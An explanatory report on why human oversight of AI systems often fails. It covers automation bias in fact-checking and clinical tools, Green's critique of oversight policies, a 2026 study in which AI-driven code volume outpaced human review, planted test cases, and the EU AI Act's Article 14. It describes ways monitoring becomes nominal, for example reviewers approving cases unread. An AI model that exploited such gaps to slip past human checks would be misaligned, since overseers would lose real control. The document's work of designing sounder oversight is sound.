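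How an AI assistant presents its help affects how much people rely on it. Jain and colleagues found that people relied too much on a fact-checking assistant when it displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence, and trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem from scratch.

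Not every study finds that people copy AI advice. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, doctors with a chatbot's help wrote notes that were almost indistinguishable from those of doctors without it. This is good evidence that the doctors didn't copy the chatbot wholesale, but it doesn't show whether they would have caught a serious mistake.

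### When a human reviewer provides false reassurance

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies on how people should oversee algorithms in areas such as criminal justice and welfare. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some let an official overrule the algorithm, and others demand "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people can't reliably provide the protection any of these policies promise.

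His evidence includes cases of people trusting an algorithm too much and of people wrongly overruling one. Police in London judged three times as many of a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct as actually were. American judges often overruled algorithms that recommended releasing a defendant before trial, and when they did, they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Letting people overrule an algorithm can therefore add a new bias without removing the algorithm's existing one.

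Green's larger concern is that a human reviewer can make a faulty system seem acceptable. Because a person will make the final decision, officials can approve a tool they don't fully trust. When the tool fails, that person is blamed instead of those who bought or designed it. Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm is suitable and that the planned human oversight works, and then get public approval.

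Most of this evidence concerns older prediction tools, and some of it shows people catching errors. Green cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overruled many of the algorithm's mistakes. The research is also mainly about people who see the algorithm's advice before deciding, so it is weaker evidence about reviewers who judge a case independently. But his demand for evidence is reasonable. A developer who calls a human reviewer a safeguard should be able to say how many mistakes that reviewer catches.

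### Reviewing more code than people can read

Even a good reviewer can fail when there is too much to review. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company that in June 2025 set out to double the number of code changes each engineer completed. They had records of 196,212 proposed changes by 802 developers. By April 2026, the volume of changes had grown 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. These are the shares of changes that received each kind of review:

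| Kind of review | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Reviewers were doing at least as much work as before. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but silently approved about twice as many as before. Because volume grew, the total number of changes with a written human comment rose by roughly two-thirds.

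The company didn't undo a larger share of changes afterwards, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Much of the earlier review may have caught few problems, or the damage may take longer to appear. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss many defects and can't show whether the code has become harder to maintain. The study also covers only one company, which was unusually keen on AI.

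Reviewers do sometimes scrutinize AI-written code. After the company set its target, changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to completion than comparable changes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code.

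Counting reviews is a poor way to measure human oversight. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated changes on GitHub, a code-sharing site, received no review, and that AI agents did much of the reviewing of the rest. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that the amount of code that goes through human approval doesn't show whether the approval changed any decision.

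### Conditions for a real decision

A person at the end of the chain should have few enough cases to examine each one properly. Someone who reviews for six hours a day and spends ten minutes on each case can handle 36 a day. The cascade in the earlier example, which passes 285 of 100,000 items to people, would give one reviewer about eight days of work. If cases arrive faster than reviewers can handle them, the developer needs more reviewers or a better filter, because asking the same people to work faster will lead them to approve cases without examining them properly.

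Reviewers should record their own judgement before they see the AI's verdict. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the methods that reduce over-reliance. Reviewers can then look at the AI's answer and change their minds, so they still benefit when the AI is right. Keeping both judgements also shows how often the AI's verdict changed the decision, and whether the change was an improvement. Judging each case first takes longer than checking a verdict, which is another reason to keep the number of cases small.

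Extra time helps reviewers little if the evidence is hard to inspect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports that people accept fewer wrong outputs when checking takes less effort or when the consequences of a mistake are more obvious. A reviewer deciding whether to allow a deletion should see which files will disappear and whether a backup exists, instead of working this out from a command.

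The reviewer must also have the authority to refuse. Software that lets them refuse isn't enough if a manager can overrule every refusal or if the reviewer's pay depends on how many cases they approve. A developer can check this by looking at how often refused actions went ahead anyway. If nearly all of them did, the reviewer was only giving advice.

Planted test cases show whether a reviewer catches harmful cases. The developer mixes cases with known answers into the normal work and tells reviewers that some cases are planted, but not which ones. Approving a planted case must not cause real harm. If two of a reviewer's 36 daily cases are planted harmful ones, there will be 60 after 30 working days. Missing 6 of the 60 would suggest a miss rate of 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 21%. Planted cases may also keep reviewers alert when real harm is rare.

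Some planted cases should be harmless, to show how often the reviewer wrongly refuses. With both kinds, the developer can adapt the cost rule to a person who checks the proxy's verdict instead of replacing it. If the proxy's error rate is *e*, and the reviewer corrects a share *f* of its errors but reverses a share *s* of its correct verdicts, review pays when

$$\bigl[e f - (1-e)s\bigr] \times C > r$$

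For example, suppose the proxy is wrong in 4% of cases, and the reviewer corrects half of those errors but reverses 1% of the correct verdicts. Every 100 reviews then remove about one error on balance. At $5 per review, that is about $500 per error removed, which is worth spending if an error costs $2,000 but not if it costs $200. If the reviewer reversed 2.1% of the correct verdicts, the reviews would create more errors than they removed.

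### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many systems used in employment, education, migration and access to essential services. *Article 14* of the Act requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

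These duties don't apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments, postponed them. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the duties will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, and to those built into products regulated by other EU laws from 2 August 2028.

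Article 14 gives reviewers the power to refuse, but it doesn't limit their workload, set a minimum time per case, or require planted tests or a judgement recorded in advance. A regulator could still ask for such measures as evidence that oversight is effective. Awareness of automation bias is a weak protection, since Green cites research in which the bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to check.

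The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must verify it separately. But this rule doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. The exception covers some of the most serious uses of the technology. Green describes the first known American case of its kind, in which Detroit police arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong.
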